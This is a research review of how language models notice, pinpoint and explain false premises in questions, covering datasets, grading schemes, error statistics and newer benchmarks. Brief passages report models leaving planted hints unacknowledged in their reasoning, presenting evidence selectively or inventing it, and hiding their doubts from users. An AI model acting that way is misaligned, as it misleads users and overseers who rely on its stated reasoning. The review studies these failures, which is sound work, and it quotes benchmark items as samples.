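# How well language models explain false premises and their own errors about them

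## What is a false premise, and what counts as explaining one?

A false premise is something untrue that a question takes for granted. The question "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" has a false premise because the San Andreas is a boundary where two plates of the earth's crust slide past each other, and it does not erupt. Any date would be wrong, so a good reply corrects the asker. False-premise questions have become a pressing problem because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer them as if the premise were true. Researchers also use the terms "false assumption" and "false presupposition". "Presupposition" comes from linguistics, where it means a condition that a speaker expects the listener to accept already. The idea that the right response is to deny the presupposition goes back to work by S. Jerrold Kaplan in 1978, which *CREPE*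 (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) follows.

A reply can be accurate and still fail because it leaves a false premise uncorrected. *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions* (Wang and Blanco, 2025) opens with a question about gold medals at the 2020 Olympics, based on the false premise that the Games took place in 2020 rather than 2021. ChatGPT correctly replied that the United States won the most gold medals but did not correct the year.

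A premise has to be something the question relies on rather than asks about. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) represents premises as triples of subject, relation and object. Someone who asks "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes that the sun has eyes, which the paper writes as (sun, has property, eye). A question has a false premise when the triple it relies on is false. "Does the sun have eyes?" does not have this false premise, because it asks whether the triple is true.

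### Why checking facts is not enough

Turning a question into a statement and checking whether it is true finds some false premises but misses others. It works for the San Andreas question, where the statement that the fault has erupted before is false. It doesn't work for "Why can bald people grow beards?", one of Wang and Blanco's examples, because bald people can grow beards. The asker is puzzled because of a false belief that head hair and facial hair are the same, and that belief appears nowhere in the wording. Similarly, someone who asks "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" knows that the moon is visible by day, but apparently expects to see it only at night.

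Strictly speaking, the definition with triples does not cover these two questions, since their triples are true. Wang and Blanco define a false assumption more broadly, as an opinion, belief or misconception held by the person asking. This fits ordinary conversation better, but applying it requires guessing what the asker believed. A medical student with no misconception could ask about bald men's beards just to learn the biology. Yu and colleagues concede that what a question presupposes is "inherently debatable", and this difficulty also affects the data.

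### The three datasets

The main evidence on how models explain false premises rests on three collections of questions.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Number of questions | Share with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | Google searches | 602 | 50% |
| CREPE | Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | 8,466 | 26% (25% in the test set) |
| FalseQA | Written to order by 20 annotators | 4,730 | 50% |

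Najoung Kim and colleagues published the (QA)² dataset in 2023. It consists of natural Google search queries, according to *I Could've Asked That* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Wang and Blanco write that crowdworkers decided whether each question had a false assumption and wrote an answer to it. The questions average under eight words. *PreWoMe* (2023), which used the dataset for testing, reports 32 questions to serve as examples and 570 for evaluation, with false premises in exactly half of each set.

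For CREPE, Yu and colleagues paired each Reddit question with its most upvoted comment. Annotators first discarded subjective questions and uninformative comments. They then judged whether the comment pointed out a wrong assumption and, if so, wrote down the assumption and its correction, each as a concise sentence that makes sense on its own. Two people did this independently, and further annotators settled disagreements. The false premises are often implied rather than stated. In a sample of 50, 30% lay in the main predicate ("How exactly is current stored in power plants?"). In 22%, the asker wrongly ascribed a property to something, and in another 22%, the asker wrongly linked facts, usually as cause and effect.

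The annotators were told to assume that the comment was right. This saved a lot of searching, but it can make the labels wrong when the comment is wrong. For example, one user asked why helicopters do not rescue hikers from Mount Everest, and the top comment explained that the air is too thin. The label is therefore "no false premise", although the researchers' search found a Wikipedia passage about helicopter flights on the mountain.

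The questions in FalseQA are deliberately artificial. Hu and colleagues gave each annotator a source word to inspire a question with an obvious false premise. The annotator then changed as little as possible to make the premise true, for example by replacing Edison with Bill Gates in a request to list software he developed. Each false-premise question also has a written explanation (two in the test set), which had to do more than negate the premise. Pairing the questions makes it harder for a model to score well by recognizing a style of question. The method also produces some very strange English. Wang and Blanco cite "What is the length of the air?", which an annotator corrected by changing "air" to "arm".

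Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 21%. They compare their estimate with 25% in CREPE and 21% from Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*. However, Kim and colleagues' figure is the share of *unanswerable* search questions, not of all questions, that are unanswerable because of a presupposition nobody could verify. If the WildChat estimate is right, false premises are almost four times as common in (QA)² and FalseQA as in ordinary chat.

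### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose 25 of 100 questions have a false premise. A model flags 30 questions, and 20 of those flags are right. It therefore missed 5 false premises and wrongly flagged 10 sound questions.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model sorted correctly: 20 flagged rightly plus 65 left alone rightly, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of flags that were right: 20 of 30, or 0.67.
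- Recall is the share of false premises that the model caught: 20 of 25, or 0.80.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.73. It is high only when both are high.

Accuracy is misleading when the classes are uneven. On the same 100 questions, a model that never flags anything is 75% accurate but catches no false premises. Yu and colleagues therefore use macro-F1 on CREPE, which is the average of the F1 for the false-premise questions and the F1 for the sound ones. The model that never flags anything gets 0 on the false-premise questions and 0.86 on the sound ones, for an average of about 0.43. On the real test set, it scores 42.9 out of 100. People who searched the web without seeing the top comment scored 70.9, so a model scoring around 70 does about as well as a person with a search engine. People who had the comment scored 85.1.

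Recall alone can mislead just as badly. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a version of GPT-3 given no examples caught 98.5% of the false premises in FalseQA, but its overall accuracy was only 53.2%. Since half the questions are sound, it must also have flagged about 92% of the sound ones.

These measures can also be used to test whether fact-checking is enough to detect false premises. Wang and Blanco had GPT-4 turn each question into a statement, then passed the statement, with evidence, to MiniCheck, a system that estimates whether a text supports a claim. Given evidence that people had written or found, MiniCheck reached 54.4 F1 on CREPE. GPT-4o reached 62.6 when asked directly whether each question had a false assumption, with no evidence. On FalseQA, which has no such human evidence, GPT-4o's lead was smaller, with an accuracy of 73.8% against 71.2%. Wang and Blanco conclude that simple prompting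 beats fact-checking even with human evidence, but this does not hold on (QA)², where MiniCheck scored 75.7% and GPT-4o 72.3%. A likely reason is that false premises in search queries tend to be stated more or less openly, as in the San Andreas example, while those on Reddit tend to be implicit, as in the bald-and-bearded example. Fact-checking works well enough on open premises but falls well short on implicit ones.

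### Three meanings of "explaining the error"

A model might answer the San Andreas question with "1906", the year of the great San Francisco earthquake. A person who then asks it to explain the error could want quite different things.

The person may want to know what is false in the question. It assumes that faults of this type erupt, and they do not. This explanation concerns the user's error, and anyone can check it against a geology textbook. Yu and colleagues ask for this kind of explanation in CREPE, and Wang and Blanco test it when they have models explain false premises.

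Or the person may want to know what is false in the model's own answer, for example that 1906 is the date of an earthquake and so cannot be the date of an eruption. The model then has to find the error in text it has just produced. A pilot experiment by Hu and colleagues offers indirect evidence on this. Asked "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?", GPT-3 replied that tiger eggs are larger. Asked "Do tigers lay eggs?", it replied that they do not. Three other large models of the time (Bloom, OPT and Jurassic-1) also accepted that tigers lay eggs in the first question and denied it in the second. The models therefore had the knowledge needed to catch the mistake. But the experiment tested the premise with a fresh question, without showing a model its earlier answer and asking what was wrong with it. A model might well pass one test and fail the other.

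Finally, the person may want to know what happened inside the model to produce "1906". A model can easily write a plausible explanation, for instance that the fault's name often appears near that date in its training text, but it may have no way of knowing whether that explanation is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model, suitably prompted, can reach internal information that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour.

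The evidence that models can explain their own behaviour is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal processes did so more accurately than other models could, although the ability was not always present before training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) doubts that results like this amount to introspection, because a model already works in its own internal format, which any other model would first have to translate. Even if they do, an ordinary model's explanation of its own error deserves little trust without separate evidence. A model may correctly explain why the San Andreas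 cannot erupt, but that is not evidence that it knows why it answered "1906".

### Noticing and pinpointing

To pinpoint a false premise is to state which part of the question is false. A model can signal that something is wrong without doing this. Yu and colleagues give an example in which a Reddit user asked how anything can ever happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The mistake is to think that both forces act on the same object and so cancel out. The researchers collected six replies from GPT-3, varying the prompt and the randomness of the output. Several contained a "however" or "but" that marked some disagreement with the question, yet none identified the misunderstanding. Most also added new physics errors, such as the claim that the reaction comes slightly later than the action.

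Whether a reply of this sort counts as a success depends on the scoring. Many studies use a model judge, a language model that grades the replies of other models, and the instructions to the judge vary:

- *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces a judge's instructions that give full credit to a reply which challenges the premise "explicitly or implicitly", even by reframing the question.
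- Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, have the judge record whether the reply agrees with the user's claim, disagrees with it or stays neutral.
- Wang and colleagues use a scale on which 1 means that the reply ignored or reinforced the false claim, and 3 that it expressed doubt or suggested verifying the claim. A reply earns 4 or 5 only if it states clearly that the claim is false and explains why, with at most minor errors.
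- Wang and Blanco, who used human graders for this part, fail an explanation if it does not pinpoint the false premise, and also if it pinpoints the premise but adds any other false fact.

A reply like "I'm not sure that's right, you may want to check" would probably get the full mark under the lenient instructions, a neutral label from Sathyanathan and colleagues' judge, a 3 out of 5 on the graded scale, and a fail from the human graders.

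The same caution applies to the word "hallucination", which means a false statement that a model presents as fact. Under Wang and Blanco's rule, a single invented detail disqualifies an otherwise correct explanation. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small model that runs on users' devices, instead counts confident answers to questions where the model should have abstained or corrected the premise. It reports that the model "confabulated" in this way on 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions. By that measure, ChatGPT's reply about the Olympics would presumably be a confabulation too, although the United States did win the most gold medals.

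## How often do direct explanations name the false part?

A direct explanation is a model's free-text account, written in one go, of what is false in a question. Wang and Blanco tested how often such explanations are right, using two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They told the models that every question had a false premise and asked them to pinpoint it. GPT-4o still failed on 14% of the questions from (QA)², 33% of those from CREPE and 7% of those from FalseQA. Llama 3 70B failed on 19%, 34% and 16%, respectively.

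### How the test worked

Wang and Blanco randomly chose 100 false-premise questions per dataset from those that GPT-4o had correctly flagged with the help of sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. Both models then explained the false premises in these 300 questions.

The prompt stated that the question "contains at least 1 false assumption" and asked for an explanation pinpointing it. It also included four worked examples and evidence about the question. In one example, the question is "How do betta fish survive without oxygen?" and the explanation names the false assumption that betta fish can survive without oxygen, then adds that they need it. The models could therefore copy a pattern of one sentence for the false premise and one for the correction.

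Two graduate students, who could see the dataset's own answers, graded the explanations. They failed any explanation that missed the false premise or added another false claim, and gave no partial credit.

The graders agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.65 on (QA)², 0.68 on CREPE and 0.73 on FalseQA. Wang and Blanco call this substantial agreement. But if both graders passed explanations at about the reported rates, these kappas imply that they disagreed on roughly 10, 14 and 6 explanations in every 100, or about one disagreement for every two failures. Wang and Blanco do not explain how the graders settled these cases, and a more lenient pair could probably have lowered each failure rate by several points.

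Human grading does avoid a statistical problem with model judges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that significance tests run directly on a model judge's scores produce too many false findings, which can happen even when the judge agrees closely with people.

### How much of the gap between the models is secure

With only 100 questions per dataset, the scores have large sampling error. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* from *n* questions is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 6.8 percentage points either way for GPT-4o's 0.86 on (QA)².

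Even that is slightly too confident for samples of this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly toward one half and never runs below 0 or above 1. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

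(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Applied to the reported accuracies, it gives these ranges for the failure rates:

| Dataset | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o failure rate (95% interval) | Llama 3 70B accuracy | Llama 3 70B failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | 0.86 | 14% (9–22%) | 0.81 | 19% (13–28%) |
| CREPE | 0.67 | 33% (25–43%) | 0.66 | 34% (25–44%) |
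| FalseQA | 0.93 | 7% (3–14%) | 0.84 | 16% (10–24%) |

The two models' intervals overlap on every dataset, but one model could still be better than the other. Both models explained the same questions, so the fair way to compare them is question by question. Arawjo recommends this because it cancels out noise that affects both results, such as a run of unusually hard questions.

The standard tool is McNemar's test, which Wang and Blanco use elsewhere in their paper. It ignores the questions on which both models passed or both failed. It looks only at those where exactly one model failed, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Wang and Blanco report only the totals for this experiment, so the number of shared failures is unknown. The totals still limit what the test could show (the thresholds below are for the "mid-p" version, which is a little less strict than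 the exact one):

- On CREPE, the models differ by a single failure. No pattern of shared failures could make that significant.
- On (QA)², they differ by five. The gap would pass the usual 5% threshold only if Llama also failed on every one of the 14 questions that GPT-4o failed on.
- On FalseQA, they differ by nine. The gap would pass if the models shared at least two of GPT-4o's seven failures.

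Two shared failures on FalseQA is a modest requirement, because if one model fails a question, the other is more likely than average to fail it too. But a stricter threshold that accounts for the three comparisons would require five. So GPT-4o is probably better than Llama 3 70B at explaining false premises in FalseQA. For the other two datasets, the experiment doesn't show which model is better.

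### Why Reddit questions are harder

Accuracy differed much more clearly between datasets than between models. GPT-4o's accuracy was 19 points lower on CREPE than on (QA)², with a 95% interval of about 7 to 30 points. Llama's was 15 points lower, with an interval of about 3 to 27.

The most likely reason is that the false premises in CREPE are often implicit. When a question openly states that betta fish survive without oxygen, a model can succeed by negating the question's own words. A question like the one about bald people and beards may have several candidates for the false belief, so knowing that there is one helps less.

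Yu and colleagues found the same difficulty in 2022 with much weaker models. They gave small text-generation models Reddit questions known to contain a false premise, and had the models write out the premise and a correction. People rated the output for 200 questions from 0 to 3. The models mostly named something the asker did presuppose, but about half the time that presupposition was true. Models using passages from Wikipedia scored 1.8 for the premise and 0.6 for the correction, while the human-written versions scored 2.8 and 2.7.

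Giving the models the top Reddit comment, which normally contains the correction, raised one model's score for corrections from 0.6 to 1.9, but its score for identifying the asker's false premise stayed at 1.8. These scores can't be compared with the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which are far more capable models and were scored differently. But difficulty identifying the false premise, even with good evidence, may partly explain why both failed on a third of the CREPE questions despite having evidence in the prompt.

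Some of the failures may come from problems in the dataset. Yu and colleagues had people search the web and judge whether questions had false premises, then examined 44 cases in which the person disagreed with the official label. They attributed 43% of these to inherent disagreement, mostly because the language was ambiguous or it was unclear whether the asker had made the assumption. Inconsistent information on the web accounted for another 23%, and wrong labels for 11%. If people can't agree on whether a question has a false premise, they will also disagree about which premise is false, and a model that names a defensible premise other than the labeled one will be marked wrong.

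### Three explanations that failed

Wang and Blanco give three examples of failed explanations. They write that the errors were mainly failing to pinpoint the premise and adding false facts, but they don't say which error each example shows or which model wrote it.

One person asked whether human eyes are limited to three dimensions, or whether objects with four or more dimensions are invisible or impossible. According to the dataset, the false premise is that our eyes see in three dimensions, when they actually see only two-dimensional images. The model instead objected to the idea that we can't see four-dimensional objects because our eyes are limited to three dimensions. It then asserted that our eyes and brain perceive the world in three dimensions. The model thus failed to pinpoint the false premise and, by the dataset's standard, also added a falsehood by repeating that premise as fact.

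The dataset's answer is disputable, because each eye receives a flat image but people do perceive depth. Even so, the explanation is poor, because the part of the correction that Wang and Blanco quote supports the claim it should refute.

The second asker wanted to know how much of the ice that glaciers lose in warmer months refreezes in cooler ones. According to the dataset, the false assumption is that glaciers grow back by refreezing melted ice, when they grow by accumulating snow. The model instead wrote that the question falsely assumes *all* the lost ice comes back, and explained that many glaciers now lose more than they regain because of climate change.

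This explanation also fails to pinpoint the false part, but in a different way. What the model wrote about glaciers is true, but it was wrong about what the question assumed, because someone who asks "how much" has not assumed that the answer is "all of it". The model corrected a mistake the asker had not made and left the real one uncorrected. A reader who didn't already know how glaciers work would have trouble spotting this, since every checkable fact in the explanation is correct.

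The third question, "When did horses stop being used for glue?", falsely assumes that they have stopped. Manufacturers still make some glue from animals, including horses, for purposes such as restoration. The model replied that nobody had ever made glue from horses. It then suggested that the misconception came from the use of horse hooves and bones in glue, which contradicts its first claim.

This explanation is the most harmful of the three because it misses the false premise and also adds a false claim. The asker was right that people have made glue from horses and wrong only about whether they still do. Anyone who believed the explanation would know less about the subject than before.

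Wang and Blanco conclude that the models "still hallucinate" when they explain false premises, but they do not report how many failures were of each type. The glacier explanation fails under the grading rule even though it contains only a misreading of the question and no false statement about glaciers. GPT-4o's failure rates of 14%, 33% and 7% are therefore upper limits on how often it added a false statement about the world, and the true rates could be much lower.

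### What the models did not have to do

The models in this test were explaining the asker's mistakes, not their own. GPT-4o had already judged every question in the sample correctly, so a score of 0.93 on FalseQA doesn't measure how well GPT-4o would explain its own errors.

The models also did not have to notice that anything was wrong. In ordinary use, most failures start when a model doesn't notice the false premise. Wang and colleagues found that models rarely reject a false premise unless they are told to look for one. A user who asks when the San Andreas Fault last erupted won't give that instruction, because they don't know the question contains a false assumption.

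The hint removes another difficulty. Every question in the test had a false premise, so a model that also invents faults in sound questions would not have scored any lower for it.

Finally, the sample favours questions that GPT-4o could handle. It includes only questions that GPT-4o had already recognized as having a false premise, and a model that recognizes this has often worked out what the premise is. The evidence was probably also better than average, because questions on which it misled GPT-4o into missing the false premise could not enter the sample. In a separate analysis of 300 mistakes in spotting false premises, Wang and Blanco traced 24% to irrelevant evidence. For "How to open the door in the house?", for example, the search returned text about open houses held by landlords.

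This selection may also exaggerate GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3 70B, because it didn't exclude questions on which Llama had missed the false premise. Using only questions on which Llama had caught it might have narrowed or even closed the gap on FalseQA.

### Noticing and pinpointing combined

It would be more useful to know how often a model both notices a false premise and explains it correctly. Wang and Blanco do not report this. The rough estimate below is original to this report and uses their other published figures.

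The chance that a model both notices a false premise and pinpoints it is the chance of noticing it multiplied by the chance of pinpointing it once noticed. The explanation test measures the second chance for GPT-4o. The biased sample helps here because it contains only false premises that GPT-4o had noticed.

GPT-4o's chance of noticing a false premise has to be estimated from the test in which it judged whether questions had one. When it had evidence, GPT-4o was right on 76.2% of the 570 test questions in (QA)², so it made about 136 mistakes. Wang and Blanco report that 47.5% of the mistakes were missed false premises, or about 64. Half of the 570 questions have a false premise, so GPT-4o missed about 64 of 285 and noticed about 77%.

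The same calculation works for FalseQA. GPT-4o answered 83.5% of 1,374 questions correctly, and only 12.5% of its roughly 227 mistakes were missed false premises. It therefore missed about 28 of the 687 false premises and detected 96%.

On CREPE, GPT-4o noticed an estimated 60% of the false premises. Wang and Blanco report an F1 score of 68.2 instead of an accuracy, but they also report that 38.9% of the mistakes were missed false premises and 61.1% were sound questions wrongly flagged. Only a total of about 770 mistakes in 3,004 questions fits both the score and this split, so GPT-4o would have missed about 300 of the 751 false premises. This assumes that the score is the macro-F1 that Yu and colleagues used, which is likely because Wang and Blanco compare the two scores directly.

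| Dataset | False premises noticed | Pinpointed once noticed | Noticed and pinpointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | 77% | 86% | about 67% |
| CREPE | 60% | 67% | about 40% |
| FalseQA | 96% | 93% | about 89% |

On this estimate, GPT-4o would miss or badly explain a third of the false premises in Google searches and well over half of those on Reddit. In both cases, it would miss more than it explained badly. Out of 100 false premises in (QA)², which come from Google searches, it would miss 23 and explain another 11 badly. Out of 100 in CREPE, which come from Reddit, it would miss 40 and explain another 20 badly. FalseQA is the exception, with 4 missed and another 7 explained badly, presumably because its annotators set out to write obvious false premises.

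Sampling error alone gives the combined rate a range of about 59–72% for (QA)², 34–46% for CREPE and 83–93% for FalseQA. The error analysis may describe GPT-4o's judgments from a variant that checks a question's assumptions one at a time. If so, the combined rate would be 64% for (QA)² and 90% for FalseQA, and the CREPE rate would stay the same. The CREPE rate would change more, to 49%, if the reported score is the F1 for false-premise questions alone, because GPT-4o would then have noticed about 73% of them.

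Even these estimates are generous compared with ordinary use. To measure noticing, Wang and Blanco gave GPT-4o evidence and asked it outright whether the question contained any false assumptions, neither of which a person chatting with a model does. The high rate of noticing on FalseQA also came with false alarms, since the same figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 29% of the sound questions there and about 25% of those in (QA)². If a system asked the model to explain the false premise in every flagged question, the model would have to explain one that did not exist in each of these sound questions.

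The models tested are no longer current. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. On January 14, 2027, it also plans to end developers' access to the August 2024 version, which Wang and Blanco appear to have used, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The failure rates therefore describe what good models could do in 2024 and are weak evidence of how often a current model would get the horse and glacier examples wrong.

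## How do other and newer models compare?

Newer models correct common misconceptions much more reliably than GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did, but they still miss many false premises when they aren't warned. When they do detect a flaw, they usually identify it correctly. These findings come from eight studies that measure different things. Some test whether a model detects a flaw, others test whether it tells the user that something is wrong, and only a few test whether it identifies the specific flaw.

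### Choosing "I do not know"

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested six models on 700 questions whose false premise can be detected only through several steps of reasoning. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model has to work out that these were the 2016 Games in Rio, then recall that no Iranian won that class there.

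Each question came with three plausible wrong answers and the option "I do not know", which was the only correct choice. Models that chose it were then asked why.

| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Follow-up score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.05 | 0.06 |

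In the follow-up, which Shafiei and colleagues call a "justification", the models picked one of two ready-made reasons: that they lacked the knowledge to answer, or that the question contained false information. The first score therefore measures abstaining, and the second measures noticing at best. Neither measures pinpointing, because no model had to state what was false.

The second column is also hard to interpret. Shafiei and colleagues write that a model succeeds only if it chooses "I do not know" and then gives the right reason. If the second score is the share of all questions that passed both steps, it can't be higher than the first, yet it is for GPT-4o and DeepSeek. It could instead be the share of "I do not know" answers that came with the right reason. In that case, Claude passed both steps on about 11% of the questions, Gemini on 8% and GPT-4o on 6%. This would put Claude first,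 while the other reading puts Gemini first.

The results are poor on either reading. Only Claude and Gemini chose "I do not know" more often than the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Claude's lead warrants some caution because a smaller Claude model drafted the questions. Gemini's score fell from 0.29 to 0.18 when it had to write a short explanation with its answer.

### Challenging false claims

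Sathyanathan and colleagues tested whether models challenge claims on a much larger scale. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and wrote five queries for each: a question about the claim, a tentative statement of belief in it, a firm statement of belief that appeals to evidence, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with citations. A model judged whether replies agreed with the claim, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 of 0.93.

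The tests, from December 2025, compared six models with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) switched on and with it off or at a minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 74% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%, GPT-5 Mini 68%, Qwen 3 8B 67%, Qwen 3 32B 66% and GPT-OSS 20B 58%.

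Part of the improvement may come from models disagreeing more often rather than judging better. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's score rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones. Reasoning models also gave fewer neutral replies, so their wrong answers tended to be more definite.

The phrasing of the query mattered more than whether the model used reasoning. On the most demanding queries, which ask for a one-sided article, reasoning models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims. A model that writes such an article may be following instructions rather than failing to recognize that the claim is false, but the article could still mislead readers.

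Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57% of these failures, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 82% of those uncertain cases, it then made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim, and later steps built on those errors until the conclusion looked coherent. In 43% of all the failures, the model picked out supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

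Sathyanathan and colleagues call the selective use of evidence deceptive. But half of the 240 replies answered requests for a supporting article, which involves some one-sidedness. The more useful finding is that many of these models left their doubts out of their replies.

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, also measures whether models challenge a question, but its questions make no sense at all. Its second version has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written with real technical terms so that they look legitimate. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it raises some problems but still engages, and red if it answers as though the question were sound.

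Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, reports green rates from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest. The best results from other developers were 78% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 67% for xAI's Grok 4.20, and 48% each for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%, and Mistral Large scored 2%. On May 7, 2026, the project's GitHub page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, added OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39.

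Arena calls these figures detection rates, which is misleading because the benchmark measures pushback. *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis' critique of the method, points out that a model can detect the nonsense and still get a red grade. One question used the made-up legal term "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard term, but then defined it and built a scoring scheme around it. All three judges gave the response the lowest grade.

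The objection is right about what the score means, but it barely affects the ranking. Ashita Orbis searched 3,242 red replies for explicit remarks that something was nonsensical or not a real concept, and found them in 6%. On a scale from 0 to 2, raising all of those replies to amber would lift DeepSeek's average from 0.43 to 0.48 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. There is also a good case for grading this way, because a user who receives a detailed scoring scheme for an invented concept may well use it, even if the model detected the problem.

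A bigger problem is that the grading favours short replies. The judges assess whether the answer outweighs the pushback, so a model that objects and then writes at length tends to lose marks. Ashita Orbis found that reasoning made Claude's replies slightly shorter and other models' replies longer on average, which may partly explain why it lowered the scores of many OpenAI and Google models. GPT-5.2, one of the three judges, also gave OpenAI's models 0.26 points more than the other two did.

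### Naming the right fault

Three studies come closer to pinpointing. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write 585 patient questions around common cancer myths, and had cancer physicians check them. One question is from someone whose 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma. The mother's companions have told her that this means no treatment, and the person asks what to expect. A good reply explains that even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

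GPT-4o graded the replies. A reply got −1 if it missed the false premise, 0 if it seemed aware of a problem but did not fully identify or correct it, and 1 if it dealt with the premise accurately. The top grade roughly measures pinpointing, although a reply can also get it by questioning the premise.

GPT-5 earned the top grade on 42.1% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet on 40.0%, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 27.2% and GPT-4o on 5.8%. The project's website, *Cancer-Myth* (2026), currently lists the same figures, and GPT-5 is still the best of the 17 models there. With 585 questions, the gaps between the top three are well within sampling error. All the models did badly on questions that assumed no treatment was possible or that a side effect was inevitable.

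These rates do not show how often the models fail real patients, because Zhu and colleagues looked for hard questions. They kept a candidate only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had missed its false premise entirely. About half of the candidates came from the search aimed at GPT-4o, so its 5.8% is partly a result of that selection. No search targeted the newer models, so their scores are more informative, but they too faced questions selected because similar models had failed.

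Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, measured whether models notice a flaw in a request and, separately, how well they identify its cause. They gave 11 models 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products and books, along with data about the user and the items. One user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the data don't include type size. Nobody told the models to look for flaws. Three model judges decided whether each reply showed that the model had noticed the flaw. If so, they gave the reply 2 points for identifying the root cause, 1 for an incomplete or imprecise diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one.

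On average, the models noticed 51.5% of the flaws and earned 84% of the available points for locating the ones they noticed. GPT-5.5 noticed 59.6% and earned 92% of the points, while Llama 3.1 70B noticed 22.7% and earned 61%. Partial diagnoses earn half the points, so a model's share of full diagnoses can be lower than its share of points. GPT-5.5 fully identified the cause in between 83% and 92% of the cases it noticed, or about 50% to 55% of all the flawed requests.

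Noticing the flaws is therefore the larger problem, as it was in the estimates for GPT-4o on search and Reddit questions. But only some of these flaws are false premises. The models noticed 10% of requests that left out necessary information, such as a preference, and 63% of those that contradicted themselves or the data. The contradictory requests are closer to questions with false premises, such as one about eruptions of the San Andreas Fault. The models rarely reported flaws in sound requests. In a test with 400 pairs of sound and flawed requests, Chen and colleagues found that they did so for 0.55% of the sound ones.

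*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) includes the newest models. The task was to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Lin and colleagues took 1,800 sound questions and made a flawed version of each, for example by adding a contradiction or asking for something the database did not contain. They tested 16 models with three prompts. In the first they just asked for SQL, in the second they warned that the question might contain errors, and in the third they said that it was flawed. Two language models judged whether each model detected a flaw and whether it identified the right type.

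| Model | No warning: noticed / right type | "May contain errors": noticed / right type | "Is flawed": noticed / right type | Sound questions accepted when told they were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% / 48% | 67% / 65% | 85% / 75% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% / 41% | 72% / 69% | 93% / 85% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% / 38% | 65% / 63% | 85% / 79% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% / 27% | 71% / 69% | 92% / 83% | 70% |
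| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25% / 24% | 63% / 57% | 93% / 77% | 26% |
| Average of all 16 | 32% / 31% | 67% / 62% | 93% / 79% | 32% |

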